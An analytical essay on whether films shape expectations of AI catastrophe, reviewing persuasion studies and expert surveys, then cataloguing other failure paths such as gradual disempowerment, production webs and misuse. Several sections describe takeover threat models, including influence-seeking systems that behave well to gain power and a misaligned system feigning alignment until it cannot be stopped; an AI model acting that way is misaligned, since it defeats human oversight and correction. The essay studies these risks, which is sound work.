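Melanie Green and Timothy Brock (2000) had people read a story about a psychiatric patient who kills a little girl in a shopping mall, and studied how absorbed they became, which the researchers call transportation. More absorbed readers held more beliefs that fitted the story, for example about how common such attacks are. Labelling the text as fact or fiction made little difference. The researchers mostly measured absorption and didn't control it, so people who already feared such attacks may have found the story more gripping.

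Kurt Braddock and James Dillard's 2016 meta-analysis of several dozen studies of persuasive stories found an average correlation of about 0.17 between exposure to a story and beliefs that agree with it, and about 0.19 for attitudes. A correlation of 0.17 roughly corresponds to 58 percent of a story's readers accepting its claim, compared with 42 percent of people who hadn't read it. The effect is real, but most readers would have believed the same thing without the story.

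Stories can also change beliefs other than the ones researchers expected. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments in which dystopian fiction made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. The experiments found no evidence for the conventional view that such stories make people lose trust in politics. By analogy, a film about a robot uprising might change what a viewer thinks people are justified in doing about the risk without changing her estimate of it.

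### The "killer robots" experiment

One political science experiment comes much closer to the subject. It concerns autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a treaty against these weapons call them "killer robots", and their opponents say the name scares the public with images from films. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested that accusation in a survey experiment, published in 2018 as "Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact? Yes and No", and summarised it on the politics site Good Authority.

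Researchers asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which of several popular science-fiction films and series they had seen. Half the respondents got this question before the questions about autonomous weapons, so that they would have the films in mind, and half got it afterwards. The researchers also varied whether they called the weapons "killer robots". Neither the label nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. An earlier survey by Carpenter also found that support for a ban campaign stayed the same when she left "killer robots" out of its name.

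The "yes" in the title refers to enthusiasts. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the most devoted viewers were even more opposed when the questions about films came first. The first result doesn't show that films changed anyone's mind, because people who watch a lot of science fiction may differ from others in many ways. The second is better evidence because the researchers varied the order of the questions, but it concerns a small part of the sample.

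The experiment found no overall effect, but it tested only a reminder of films that people had seen years earlier. Such a reminder may do nothing even if the films had a considerable effect when people watched them. A proper control group would need people who have never seen such films, and they are hard to find. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19 percent of respondents had seen none of several AI films such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*.

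Young and Carpenter also asked people to explain their views in their own words. Few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral, philosophical or tactical reasons. They conclude that Americans oppose autonomous weapons mainly because of the weapons themselves, rather than because of fiction. This seems likely, but people may not notice fiction's influence, since the readers Marsh and her colleagues studied couldn't always tell where their knowledge came from. The experiment also measured attitudes to banning a weapon and didn't ask people to estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

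### What the public expects from AI

The best source on judgements of likelihood is a British survey. In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal put eight short statements about AI to a sample of 1,078 people, weighted to match the UK population. The statements came from their study of hopes and fears in English-language stories about intelligent machines. People who had heard of AI said whether they recognised each statement from the media or conversation, how they felt about it, and whether they thought it would come true.

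| Statement (shortened) | Recognised | Likely | Unlikely | Concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We become over-reliant on machines, which replace people in jobs and relationships | 55% | 35% | 12% | 51% |
| Computers make daily life easier | 53% | 48% | 5% | 13% |
| Computers become more powerful than us | 44% | 30% | 16% | 45% |
| Smarter weapons strengthen our military | 30% | 42% | 7% | 34% |
| We prefer AI to human company | 20% | 18% | 25% | 51% |
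| Medicine lets us live forever | 19% | 19% | 28% | 21% |
| AI becomes the perfect friend | 16% | 18% | 26% | 30% |
| We become more machine than human | 13% | 12% | 30% | 38% |

The four statements people recognised most often were also the four they thought most likely. We would expect this if Bostrom is right that familiar futures feel more real. But we would also expect it if journalists and ordinary people talked more about things that really are more likely, and a survey taken once can't separate the two explanations.

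Cave and colleagues call the third statement "Uprising", but it doesn't mention a revolt. A person can expect computers to become more powerful than humans without expecting them to attack, so the 30 percent who thought it likely aren't necessarily repeating a film plot. When 622 respondents described AI in their own words, a quarter mentioned robots but only 14 people mentioned fiction, two of whom named *The Terminator*. The researchers say 14 is too few to draw conclusions from.

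The statement about over-reliance was better known and caused more concern than the one about powerful computers. It is also fairly close to gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence through many small handovers to AI. The result counts a little against the idea that dramatic plots have stopped people from thinking of dull ones. However, the respondents only had to recognise the dull possibility on a list they were given, while someone writing her own list would have to think of it herself.

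Kelley and colleagues surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries in July 2019. Forty percent said they had learned about AI from films or television shows, compared with 45 percent from social media, 42 percent from television reports and 13 percent from products they had used. One American wondered whether nobody watches films, since "It ALWAYS ends badly". When asked for their feelings about AI, about 30 percent of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and France expressed worry, compared with 14 percent in South Korea and 9 percent in India. The researchers link the worry in the English-speaking countries to claims about the press and media there, but warn that Indian survey panels tend to give socially desirable answers.

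Both surveys date from before chatbots became common. Far more people have now used an AI system, and that experience may have displaced some of what they learned from films. *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, a 2026 Hungarian review of English-language work up to 2025, concludes that science fiction's effect is complex and depends heavily on context.

### AI researchers

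Professionals might be less open to this kind of influence because they know how the systems work, or more open because many of them love science fiction. *Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell you* (Dillon, 2022) describes interviews that Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard held with twenty AI researchers in Britain. *What AI researchers read*, the paper based on these interviews, calls them a pilot study and sorts the influence of literature into six areas: research focus, career choice, the formation of communities, communication with the public, ethical thinking, and models of future societies.

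In most of the examples the influence is mild. A researcher on network technology recalled that William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* made his team think about a cooler interface, but didn't give them their research ideas. Another researcher chose robotics partly because of Asimov. One large research centre named common rooms after Asimov and the novelist Iain M. Banks, and a researcher took this as a hint that she ought to read them. Several said they have to deal with *The Terminator* and similar stories when they explain their work, often by saying how much the stories differ from the science.

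Dillon thinks that direct influence is rare and that many reports of it are apocryphal. Arthur C. Clarke, for instance, proposed the communications satellite in a letter to a magazine, not in a story as people often say. The last area, models of future societies, is the closest to scenario writing. The researchers' examples included Kim Stanley Robinson's Mars trilogy and Banks's Culture novels, in which vastly intelligent machines look after a rich and mostly happy civilisation. If these books distort readers' expectations, they may well make them too hopeful.

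Twenty interviews can show that a kind of influence exists, but not how common it is. The researchers interviewed could also describe only the influences they remembered, and the ones they had forgotten might matter more.

Counting references does not rely on memory. *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science-Fiction in HCI Literature* (Jordan, Mubin and colleagues, 2018) reports a search for "science fiction", in six spellings, across 5,812 papers from CHI, the leading conference on how people use computers. The term appeared in 83 papers. In 31 of these the mention was trivial, such as a film genre in a recommendation system, which leaves 52 papers, or less than 1 percent. Only 21 named a particular work or author. Mentions were becoming more frequent, though, with 33 of the 83 papers dating from 2015 to 2017.

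The search would have missed a paper that discussed HAL without using the words "science fiction". More importantly, researchers cite what supports their argument, and they rarely cite a film that made a possibility seem obvious. The count makes it unlikely that science fiction is a major explicit source in this field, but it is weak evidence about an influence that people don't notice.

### Officials and presidents

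Military officials mention films more openly. Reynolds (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, collects examples from the US defence establishment. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then the second-highest officer in the armed forces, spoke of a "Terminator conundrum" about how anyone would know what is in the mind of a machine that can kill. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" that decide faster, even if badly.

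Reynolds argues that such language draws attention away from duller uses of AI, such as sorting intelligence and suggesting targets, which are already changing how armies fight. This is the crowding-out claim applied to officials. But he infers it from their public statements, and the quotations don't fit it especially well. In the film, a country loses control of its own defence system. Work used the name for a different and reasonable worry, that a rival would hand decisions to fast and unreliable machines.

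The officials' actions also count against the claim. In 2017 Work set up Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, and Lieutenant General John Shanahan ran it. Reynolds gives Maven as an example of the mundane applications that talk of Terminators may hide. Shanahan also mentioned science fiction, but he did so because he wanted doubters to believe that AI was real. He told Congress that people who hadn't seen AI at work dismissed it as science fiction.

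The political scientists J. Furman Daniel and Paul Musgrave, quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Tom Clancy Novels Shaped American Foreign Policy* (2018), have a theory of how fiction could influence officials without their noticing. They say that people build "synthetic experiences" out of fictional material, which affect how they understand the world, and they reject the idea that audiences discard the fiction and keep the facts. Carpenter, in *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*, notes that researchers have rarely examined such links with observational data. To help fill that gap, she interviewed leading campaigners against autonomous weapons and attended their events.

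One of the best-known cases involves President Ronald Reagan. According to Fred Kaplan's book *Dark Territory* (2016), in June 1983 Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. A few days later he asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether something like that could really happen. The general looked into it and reported that the problem was much worse than the president thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers.

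Kaplan's account supports the claim that a film prompted a question. People who had examined the computers answered it, and the directive followed after more than a year of work. The screenwriters had also consulted Willis Ware, a computer-security expert at RAND, so the plot contained some real knowledge. Defenders of fiction recommend using it in much this way.

The evidence for the story about Joe Biden is weaker. When he signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, the Associated Press reported that he had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, said that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, the film gave him plenty more to worry about. Reed also said that Biden had seen fake images of himself and had learned how software can imitate a voice. Reed thought the film added to a worry Biden probably already had,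 but nobody showed that it changed what the order says.

### An experiment on people who list failure paths

Stories can change what ordinary people believe, usually by a small amount, and imagining an event can make it seem more likely. It is therefore reasonable to expect some distortion in professional scenario writing, but its size and even its direction have to be inferred. The professionals in the interviews and quotations weren't listing failure paths. A 2020 survey of AI safety researchers recorded which scenarios they found likely but didn't test where their views came from. Experiments on conjunctions did include professional forecasters, but tested the effect of added detail, not of films.

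A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers would recruit people who write or judge AI scenarios and randomly assign them to watch either *Colossus* or an equally tense film about a disaster that doesn't involve AI. A day later, everyone would get the same description of a real use of AI, such as agents that maintain an electricity grid's software, and an hour to list ways it could lead to a catastrophe. Assessors who didn't know which film each person had seen would compare each listed path with the usual film plots. Finally, the participants would give probabilities to a fixed list of failure paths, half similar to films and half dull.

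If the *Colossus* group listed more takeovers and just as many other paths, the film would only have added ideas. If the group listed fewer other paths, the film would have crowded them out. The probabilities would need a separate analysis, because some people might raise their estimate for a path that resembles a film while others lowered theirs out of embarrassment. These errors could cancel out in the average, so the researchers should also report the spread of individual estimates.

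The main difficulty is finding enough participants. A correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a difference between two groups of about 0.35 standard deviations. Each group needs about 16/*d*² people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations at the usual 5 percent significance level. That means about 130 people per group, or 260 in all, and there may not be many more professional scenario writers than that in the world. Students could take part instead, but the experiment would then have the same weakness as the earlier ones.

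Nearly all the participants would already have seen *The Terminator*, so the experiment would measure the effect of one more film on top of many. The researchers could get around this by also testing a correction. They would ask a random half of the participants to first list every film plot they could think of, then look for paths not on the list. If this half found more dull paths, scenario writers would have an easy remedy, even if nobody knew how much of the problem films had caused.

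## Listing the failure paths that film plots leave out

Most of the film plots assume a single hostile system, a fast and visible crisis, and a decisive end. A writer who has listed the plots can look for the failure paths they leave out by reversing each assumption in turn and asking what kind of catastrophe would fit. Researchers have already described most of the paths she would find this way, some in detail.

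Reversing an assumption from a film plot produces only a candidate failure path. "A slow catastrophe that nobody notices" is as easy to write down as "a robot uprising", and differing from a film is no better evidence for a scenario than resembling one. A candidate counts as a failure path once somebody can explain what causes each step.

### Harm without hostility

Hostility is the easiest assumption to drop, because a system can do enormous harm while pursuing a goal that has nothing to do with people. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who once wrote that an advanced AI probably "doesn't care about us much either way" but might wipe us out while pursuing something else. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes two classic thought experiments of this kind. Nick Bostrom's machine has the sole goal of making paperclips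 and ends up using human bodies as material. Marvin Minsky's is meant to prove a mathematical conjecture and takes the Earth's resources to build computers. Both drop the hostility but keep the rest of the film plot, in which one overwhelmingly powerful system acts on its own.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent a training technique behind ChatGPT, departs further from film plots in *What failure looks like* (2019). He thinks failure will probably look different from the stereotype of a powerful, malicious system that surprises its makers, and he describes two scenarios.

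One failure path that films leave out arises because trial and error works well for goals that somebody can measure quickly. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try a thousand messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice is much harder, because nobody can quickly measure whether the help was any good. Trial and error is likewise better suited to reducing reported crimes than to preventing crime. Organisations already favour what they can measure, and AI would increase the advantage of easily measured goals by searching through far more strategies than people can.

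In this scenario, companies use AI to raise profits, police forces use it to reduce complaints, and legislators use it to look as if they are solving problems. The results are good at first, but then the easiest way to reduce complaints becomes hiding police failures and discouraging people from complaining. People notice and fix the measure, perhaps many times. As the systems grow more complicated, the fixes become too difficult for humans, so they hand that work to more systems with measurable goals. A country that slows down falls behind its rivals. Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, because people really are getting richer for much of this time.

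One reader asked whether Christiano's scenario described a future catastrophe or just current events. A scenario built on familiar problems has to explain why they become permanent. Christiano argues that human reasoning eventually can't compete with manipulation that keeps improving by trial and error. In the discussion under his post, the researcher Carl Shulman doubted that the world would stay in this condition for long. He thought people would either use fairly well-behaved AI to build better AI and undo most of the damage or, if they had lost the power to do that, go on to lose nearly all control. The scenario therefore depends on how long people can still recognise which fixes would work.

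### Many systems and no culprit

In Christiano's other scenario, many AI systems seek influence. Training tries out a huge number of behaviours and keeps those that score well. A system that wants influence has a reason to score well, because developers give more responsibility to systems that perform. Developers therefore can't use scores alone to distinguish it from one that shares their goals. If they then favour systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way to gain influence. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, but he finds it very plausible that it would do so by default.

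For years the influence-seeking systems do useful work. Occasionally something goes wrong, as when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears, and people deal with it. Meanwhile the economy comes to depend so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack causes a few systems to fail. Their failure creates conditions that other systems never met in training, so more fail, and frightened people make matters worse. The influence-seeking systems now have nothing more to gain from good behaviour, and when the worst is over they are too capable for anyone to remove.

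This scenario doesn't depend on a single system, but it still resembles a film plot because the systems' aims conflict with ours and the end is fast and destructive. Playing down that resemblance can mislead readers too. Shulman complained that Christiano's account hid it and led readers to think that no robot armies were involved, a mistake that a news article about the post seemed to have made. Christiano agreed that robot armies are an important part of the scenario, though he expected humans to lose control well before anyone could win a clean war.

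Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, questioned whether AI systems' influence would lead to collapse. He argued that the systems with the most influence also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they have a reason to police one another. A writer who uses this path would have to explain why the systems don't do this, or why they fail.

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes a catastrophe with no culprit, caused by a "production web" of automated companies. Software companies sell a tool that advises managers and later replaces them. Firms that keep their human managers are slower and lose business. The automated firms in mining, construction and utilities trade more and more with each other, and they stop using banks because human-run payments take too long, which leaves regulators without a paper trail.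 Goods are cheap and plentiful, so nobody can show a court that consumers have suffered. By the time people agree that the firms are working against human survival, the firms are well defended and supply everybody's basic needs. They then use up or destroy the farmland, the drinking water and finally the oxygen.

Critch then retells the story with different details. Engineers lose their jobs before managers do, or the banks automate themselves and keep the firms as customers. In the fastest version, the firms' factories are spreading over the Earth's surface early in the second year. Every version ends the same way, because competition eliminates any firm that slows down. He compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one stops to look in a shop window, that friend soon catches up, and it doesn't matter who is in front. Similarly, shutting down the worst company in the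 production web would leave its market to the others.

Critch advises people to look for such processes outside the usual "cast" of agents in stories about the future. Films almost always need a cast, so this is one of the clearest examples of a failure path that doesn't suit them. But it does appear in written fiction. Critch notes that his fastest version strongly resembles Philip K. Dick's short story "Autofac".

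The production web scenario may be weakest in its account of what happens inside each firm. In the discussion of the post, a critic pointed out that a firm whose AI really served its shareholders could be just as automated and efficient as the others, and asked at what point it would start using its resources against their interests. Those interests include having enough oxygen to breathe. But Critch's firms have objectives that nobody fully understands, left over from the way their software was trained. So besides competition between firms, the scenario seems to need either misalignment within them or owners who can't agree to stop.

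Governments have begun to treat interaction between agents as its own source of failure. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, covers failures in agent interaction separately from failures in governance.

### Slow loss and accumulated damage

Gradual disempowerment is a slow failure path that fast-moving film plots leave out. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) begin *Gradual Disempowerment* by asking why economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Another is that these systems need people to do the work. Kulveit and colleagues think this need matters more than we notice, because we have never seen it disappear. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas earn wages,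 and because she earns a wage too. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy.

If AI systems do nearly all work better and more cheaply, firms and governments no longer depend on people. Firms that insist on human decisions lose to competitors that let AI decide. People stop learning skills that they expect AI to take over, which makes the handover more likely. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to voters. Voters might demand laws to protect themselves, but the companies that profit from replacing them can spend their growing wealth on influencing laws and public opinion. Making every AI system perfectly obedient would not stop this process.

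Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever, while their share of economic decisions shrinks towards zero. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer afford food, energy or land, because AI systems outbid them. People living through relative disempowerment would find it hard to recognise as a catastrophe, and some people would deny that it is one.

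Kasirzadeh's accumulative path is also slow, but it ends in a collapse. Many smaller disruptions weaken society until a triggering event brings it down. Suppose that fake news destroys trust in elections, cyberattacks damage the banks, and automation puts millions of people out of work. A drought that a healthy country would survive might then be enough to cause a collapse. A historian who looked only at the last event would blame the drought. Kasirzadeh contrasts this path with "decisive" risk, in which an abrupt, large-scale event kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies accumulative risks as unintentional, involving many agents, and non-linear, meaning that the effect isn't proportional to the cause.

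It is hard to tell when damage accumulates and when society repairs it. Kasirzadeh doesn't try to locate the critical threshold, and without one, almost any list of present-day problems can look like the start of a collapse. Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the related criticism that in both papers all the feedback loops make things worse and society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He expects political movements, backlash and open conflict, which could stop the process or change its course. People might even react violently to the expectation of powerful AI, just as customers who believe a rumour can bring down a sound bank.

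Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and resist, and reply that pressure on one part of society spreads to the others. This explains why resistance might fail, but gives little idea of what it would look like. Jedlička seems right that something is missing. The gradual scenarios contain almost no struggle of any kind, so a writer who corrects for films' exaggerated struggle between humans and machines by simply reversing the plot may end up with an equally artificial story.

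### People with obedient machines

In another failure path that film plots leave out, the hostility comes from humans, and the AI does as it is told. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes two steps by which such misuse could become catastrophic. AI could help create new and highly lethal pathogens, and it could give expert knowledge to many people who now lack it, which would increase the number of possible attackers.

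People could also use AI to seize power and keep it. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the arguments on both sides of the AI debate, attributes a version of this concern to seven speakers, in which a few companies or states dominate AI and use it to watch and control whole populations. In their work on gradual disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues point out that even the worst governments have depended on people, who therefore kept some influence. A dictator with automated police and factories would need far fewer people, so such a regime might last. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) counts a stable global totalitarian regime among the major challenges, even if a revolution still had a very small chance of succeeding.

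AI could also make a war between countries more likely or more deadly. In Critch's "flash war", two countries use AI to monitor each other's weapons, and each has promised to answer an attack with total destruction. A monitoring system malfunctions and falsely reports an attack. In one version the retaliation is automatic, and in the other human officers read the report and follow their orders. Everybody dies in both versions. A human in the loop is therefore not much protection if all her information comes from the faulty system. A government might also start a war on purpose because it fears that a rival's AI will soon give the rival a decisive advantage.

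### Extinction without a fight

Bostrom gives the example of a film nobody makes, in which humanity suddenly dies out. The catastrophe is as fast as in the usual film plots, and may also be caused by a single system, but there is no struggle. Instrumental convergence gives a misaligned system a reason to avoid being switched off, and it would risk being switched off if it started a fight it might lose. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes how the system could instead pretend to be aligned, during training and afterwards, until it has more power. There would be no battle if it waited until nobody could stop it.

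The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction from AI, says that a misaligned superintelligence would wipe out humanity "either directly or as a side-effect of other operations" (examined in Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025, *The Stories We Govern By*). The word "operations" leaves out the hardest step, so a writer has to explain how one system could get the means to kill or disable nearly everyone and prepare without anyone noticing.

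How plausible this is depends partly on how fast AI improves. Christiano's scenarios assume that companies and governments have deployed AI throughout society before things go wrong. With fast enough progress, he says, his expectations "start to look more like the caricature", because the same problems would arise inside a single laboratory.

### The survey of August 2020

In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett surveyed AI safety and governance researchers about several of these paths. They contacted 135 people, mostly at leading organisations in the field, and 75 responded. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe (human extinction or something comparably bad and permanent) and to estimate the probability that each of five scenarios had happened. Respondents could also assign probability to "other scenarios".

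The five were a single hostile superintelligence that quickly takes over the world, Christiano's measurement scenario, his influence-seeking scenario, a war between humans made worse by AI, and deliberate misuse. The median probability for each was between 10 and 12.5 percent, with the single superintelligence at 10. "Other scenarios" got the highest median, 20 percent. The averages were a little higher, from 15 to 18 percent for the named scenarios and 25 percent for "other". (These averages add up to more than 100 percent, so some people must have skipped questions or given answers that didn't add up.)

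The researchers disagreed, even though the medians were similar. Nearly two-thirds of them gave 10 percent or less to at least three scenarios, yet at least one researcher gave each scenario 70 percent or more. Their median confidence in their answers was 2, on a scale from 0, for a random answer, to 6, for something as certain as the odds of a fair die. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a blog post about the results, notes that people leaned slightly towards their own field. Those in policy worried more about war and misuse, and those in technical research worried more about systems that optimize the wrong thing.

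Clarke, Carlier and Schuett concluded that the single-superintelligence scenario had received far more scrutiny than the others, although respondents didn't consider it more probable. Sixty-nine percent of respondents had lowered their estimate of it since their first year in the field. The organisers warned that they may have come to expect another catastrophe to happen first. The median respondent gave 50 percent to the superintelligence scenario and Christiano's two scenarios together, so misaligned AI remained a central concern.

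Half of the researchers surveyed thought there was at least a one-in-five chance that the catastrophe would be something the survey hadn't named. This large share for "other" is the result that matters most to someone drawing up a list of failure paths. Some respondents described the scenarios they had in mind, and most of these had no public write-up.

### What later surveys add

No later survey seems to have repeated this question, so the current balance has to be inferred from surveys on other questions. The closest was conducted in February 2026, before a meeting of people who work on existential risk. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports that 43 of 59 respondents wanted more effort on the risk of humans using AI to take over, for example by creating a permanent authoritarian state. On a scale from −2 (much less effort) to +2 (much more), the average was +0.78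 for this risk and −0.14 for takeover by misaligned AI. The negative average came almost entirely from respondents who expected human-level AI after 2032, while those who expected it sooner leaned towards more effort.

One critic objected that the organisers had invited people with similar views and recommended memos in favour of this priority. The organisers replied that many participants had probably answered before reading the memos. The question was also about where additional effort should go, so someone could believe that misaligned AI is the greatest danger and still want to put more effort into a path that hardly anyone works on.

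In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues had a broader group of 272 experts rate 24 risks over three rounds for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The experts could read each other's anonymous reasons and change their ratings. Assuming governments and companies carry on as they are, the experts expected the most severe harm before the end of 2030 from dangerous AI capabilities and from competition between developers or states, which tied at 3.49 on a scale of 1 to 5. Weapons and cyberattacks, centralization of power, and false information followed. On average, they put the probability of a catastrophe at 21.5 percent for dangerous capabilities and 16.6 percent for competition.

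Experts evidently do think of competition and centralized power, which are the sort of risks that film plots leave out. But the ranking is less informative about failure paths than it looks. "Dangerous capabilities" covers misuse, misalignment and accidents, so an expert who rated it highly could fear either terrorists or a machine takeover. The study also counts a financial loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, and a single hurricane can cost that much. The experts' risk ratings can't show what the debate has been about, although the trade site PPC Land, in *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*, presented the study as a correction to a debate "fixating on science-fiction scenarios".

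Other surveys suggest that extinction is not what most experts worry about. Ananya Karanam reports this in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, based on her University College London team's survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers. The 350 experts in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Most Think Governance Is Failing* named labour-market disruption, democratic backsliding and AI companies gaining power over their regulators among their top concerns. One respondent in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) said the top misconception about catastrophic AI risk is that it comes from rogue AI instead of slow structural harm. Someone who worries about job losses can still think that a catastrophe, if it comes, will come from a takeover. The surveys suggest that experts now consider a wide range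 of paths, but they don't establish that the less dramatic ones are more probable.

### Whether films caused the neglect

The 2020 survey found that the most film-like scenario had received the most scrutiny, but this doesn't prove good-story bias. If films were responsible, the well-studied paths should be the ones that make good films. Gradual disempowerment and the production web fit this pattern, since they would be dull to watch and few people had studied them. Two other paths don't fit. Kasirzadeh treats abrupt extinction as part of the conventional view, though it makes a terrible film, and war between countries was among the less studied scenarios in 2020 despite making an excellent one.

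Published arguments explain the attention at least as well as fiction does. Oldenburg and Papyshev trace today's warnings from the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1966 described machines that design ever better machines, through Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil to Bostrom. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) cites earlier arguments and sets out its own version as numbered premises. But fiction and argument have never been entirely separate. Vinge wrote novels, and Kasirzadeh's history of the idea begins with the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863.

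Definitions and research tools may also have narrowed which failure paths researchers studied. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event, which almost rules out slow paths from the start. Kasirzadeh suggests that researchers also relied on models of one agent acting in an environment, and such models have no obvious place for a parliament or a stock market. Critch observes that few people think technically about both AI risk and processes with many agents. Researchers may have studied a lone superintelligence more because it was easier to study.

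Some quiet paths might deserve less attention because they are less severe. This probably explains part of the neglect of the measurement scenario. In the 2020 survey's version of it, humanity permanently loses only "some influence" over the future. Lower severity doesn't explain why war and misuse received less scrutiny, since respondents had to assume an existential catastrophe in those cases too.

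Among specialists, films probably had less influence than the available arguments. Perhaps the best evidence is that researchers changed their minds after people wrote down alternatives to the superintelligence scenario. Nearly all of these alternatives had become prominent only in the four years or so before the survey. Most respondents had presumably seen *The Terminator* long before that, yet they still lowered their estimates. Films may be one reason why nobody wrote the alternatives down earlier, but there is no direct evidence of this.

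### The case for the dramatic paths

This doesn't mean that researchers should study every path equally, or that they have given takeover too much attention. Takeover can get more attention than other paths and still need more. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* largely sets takeover aside because others have discussed it at length, but still calls it much more neglected than it should be.

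There is also a good argument for preparing first for scenarios that leave no time to react. If AI slowly displaces human workers, governments can change the tax system and revise it if the results are bad. After a sudden takeover there is no second attempt, so all the useful work has to be done beforehand. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that a slow process can also pass a point of no return, and that people may not notice when it does. That is possible, and it weakens the argument without refuting it.

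The quiet path may also lead to the dramatic one. Shulman expected Christiano's slow scenario to end with AI in control of the means of force, and Christiano agreed that a robot takeover would follow fairly soon. If they are right, the quiet path describes how people lose the ability to prevent a takeover, and a writer who omits the takeover because it resembles a film plot leaves out how the scenario ends.

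Readers can also fixate on one of the quiet paths. Wei Dai, another commenter on Christiano's post, worried that a vivid story about one risk would stick in readers' minds and make them think that risk was the main or only one. Listing several paths gives some protection against this. The list below covers the paths described here, and a writer could extend it by reversing several assumptions at once.

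| Film assumption | Reversed assumption | Failure path | Work that describes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system causes the harm | Many firms and systems, with no culprit | Competing automated companies use up what humans need to live | Critch |
| One system causes the harm | Many systems fail together | A shock sets off a chain of automation failures, and influence-seeking systems keep control | Christiano |
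| The machine is hostile | Systems pursue the measurable goals people gave them | Measures replace what people actually wanted, and people can no longer correct them | Christiano |
| The machine is hostile | Hostile people use obedient machines | Attacks with new pathogens | *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* |
| The machine is hostile | Ambitious people use obedient machines | A permanent dictatorship | *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* |
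| Machines fight humans | Humans fight each other | AI triggers or worsens a war | Critch; Astral Codex Ten |
| The crisis is fast and visible | Years of small handovers, with no moment of discovery | Gradual disempowerment | Kulveit and colleagues |
| One decisive event ends the story | Damage builds up until an ordinary shock is enough | Accumulative collapse | Kasirzadeh |
| Humans see the threat and fight back | It is over before anyone can react | Sudden extinction | Bostrom's 2002 survey of existential risks |

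## Building scenarios from causes instead of plots

A writer who reverses the assumptions in films still starts from films, so she will miss any path that differs from them in a way she hasn't considered. Several methods start elsewhere, such as from the catastrophe itself or from what people need to stay alive, and work out what would have to go wrong.

### Fault trees

A fault tree is a diagram with a disaster at the top and its possible causes in layers below. The analyst needs an exact description of the disaster and whatever experts know about its causes. She asks what would directly cause the disaster, draws those events in the next layer, and joins them with a gate. An "and" gate means all of them must happen, and an "or" gate means one is enough. She repeats this for each event until she reaches events someone could observe or prevent.

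A hospital, for example, loses power if the mains supply *and* the backup generator fail. The generator fails if it has no fuel *or* won't start. The tree shows the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that are enough to cause the disaster. The hospital has two: a mains failure with an empty fuel tank, and a mains failure with a generator that won't start.

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a tree of this kind for AI. They begin with a five-step story. People build a "seed AI" that can improve itself, it produces more and more intelligent successors, these become far more intelligent than humans in every respect, they gain enough of an advantage to dominate the world, and they use it to cause a catastrophe. Barrett and Baum turn this into six conditions joined by "and":

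- Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible.
- Somebody builds a seed AI.
- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters the AI from acting on unsafe goals.

This catastrophe requires all six to be true. A storyteller could easily forget the last two, because a plot gives no reason to ask whether the machine might correct its own goals or back down when threatened.

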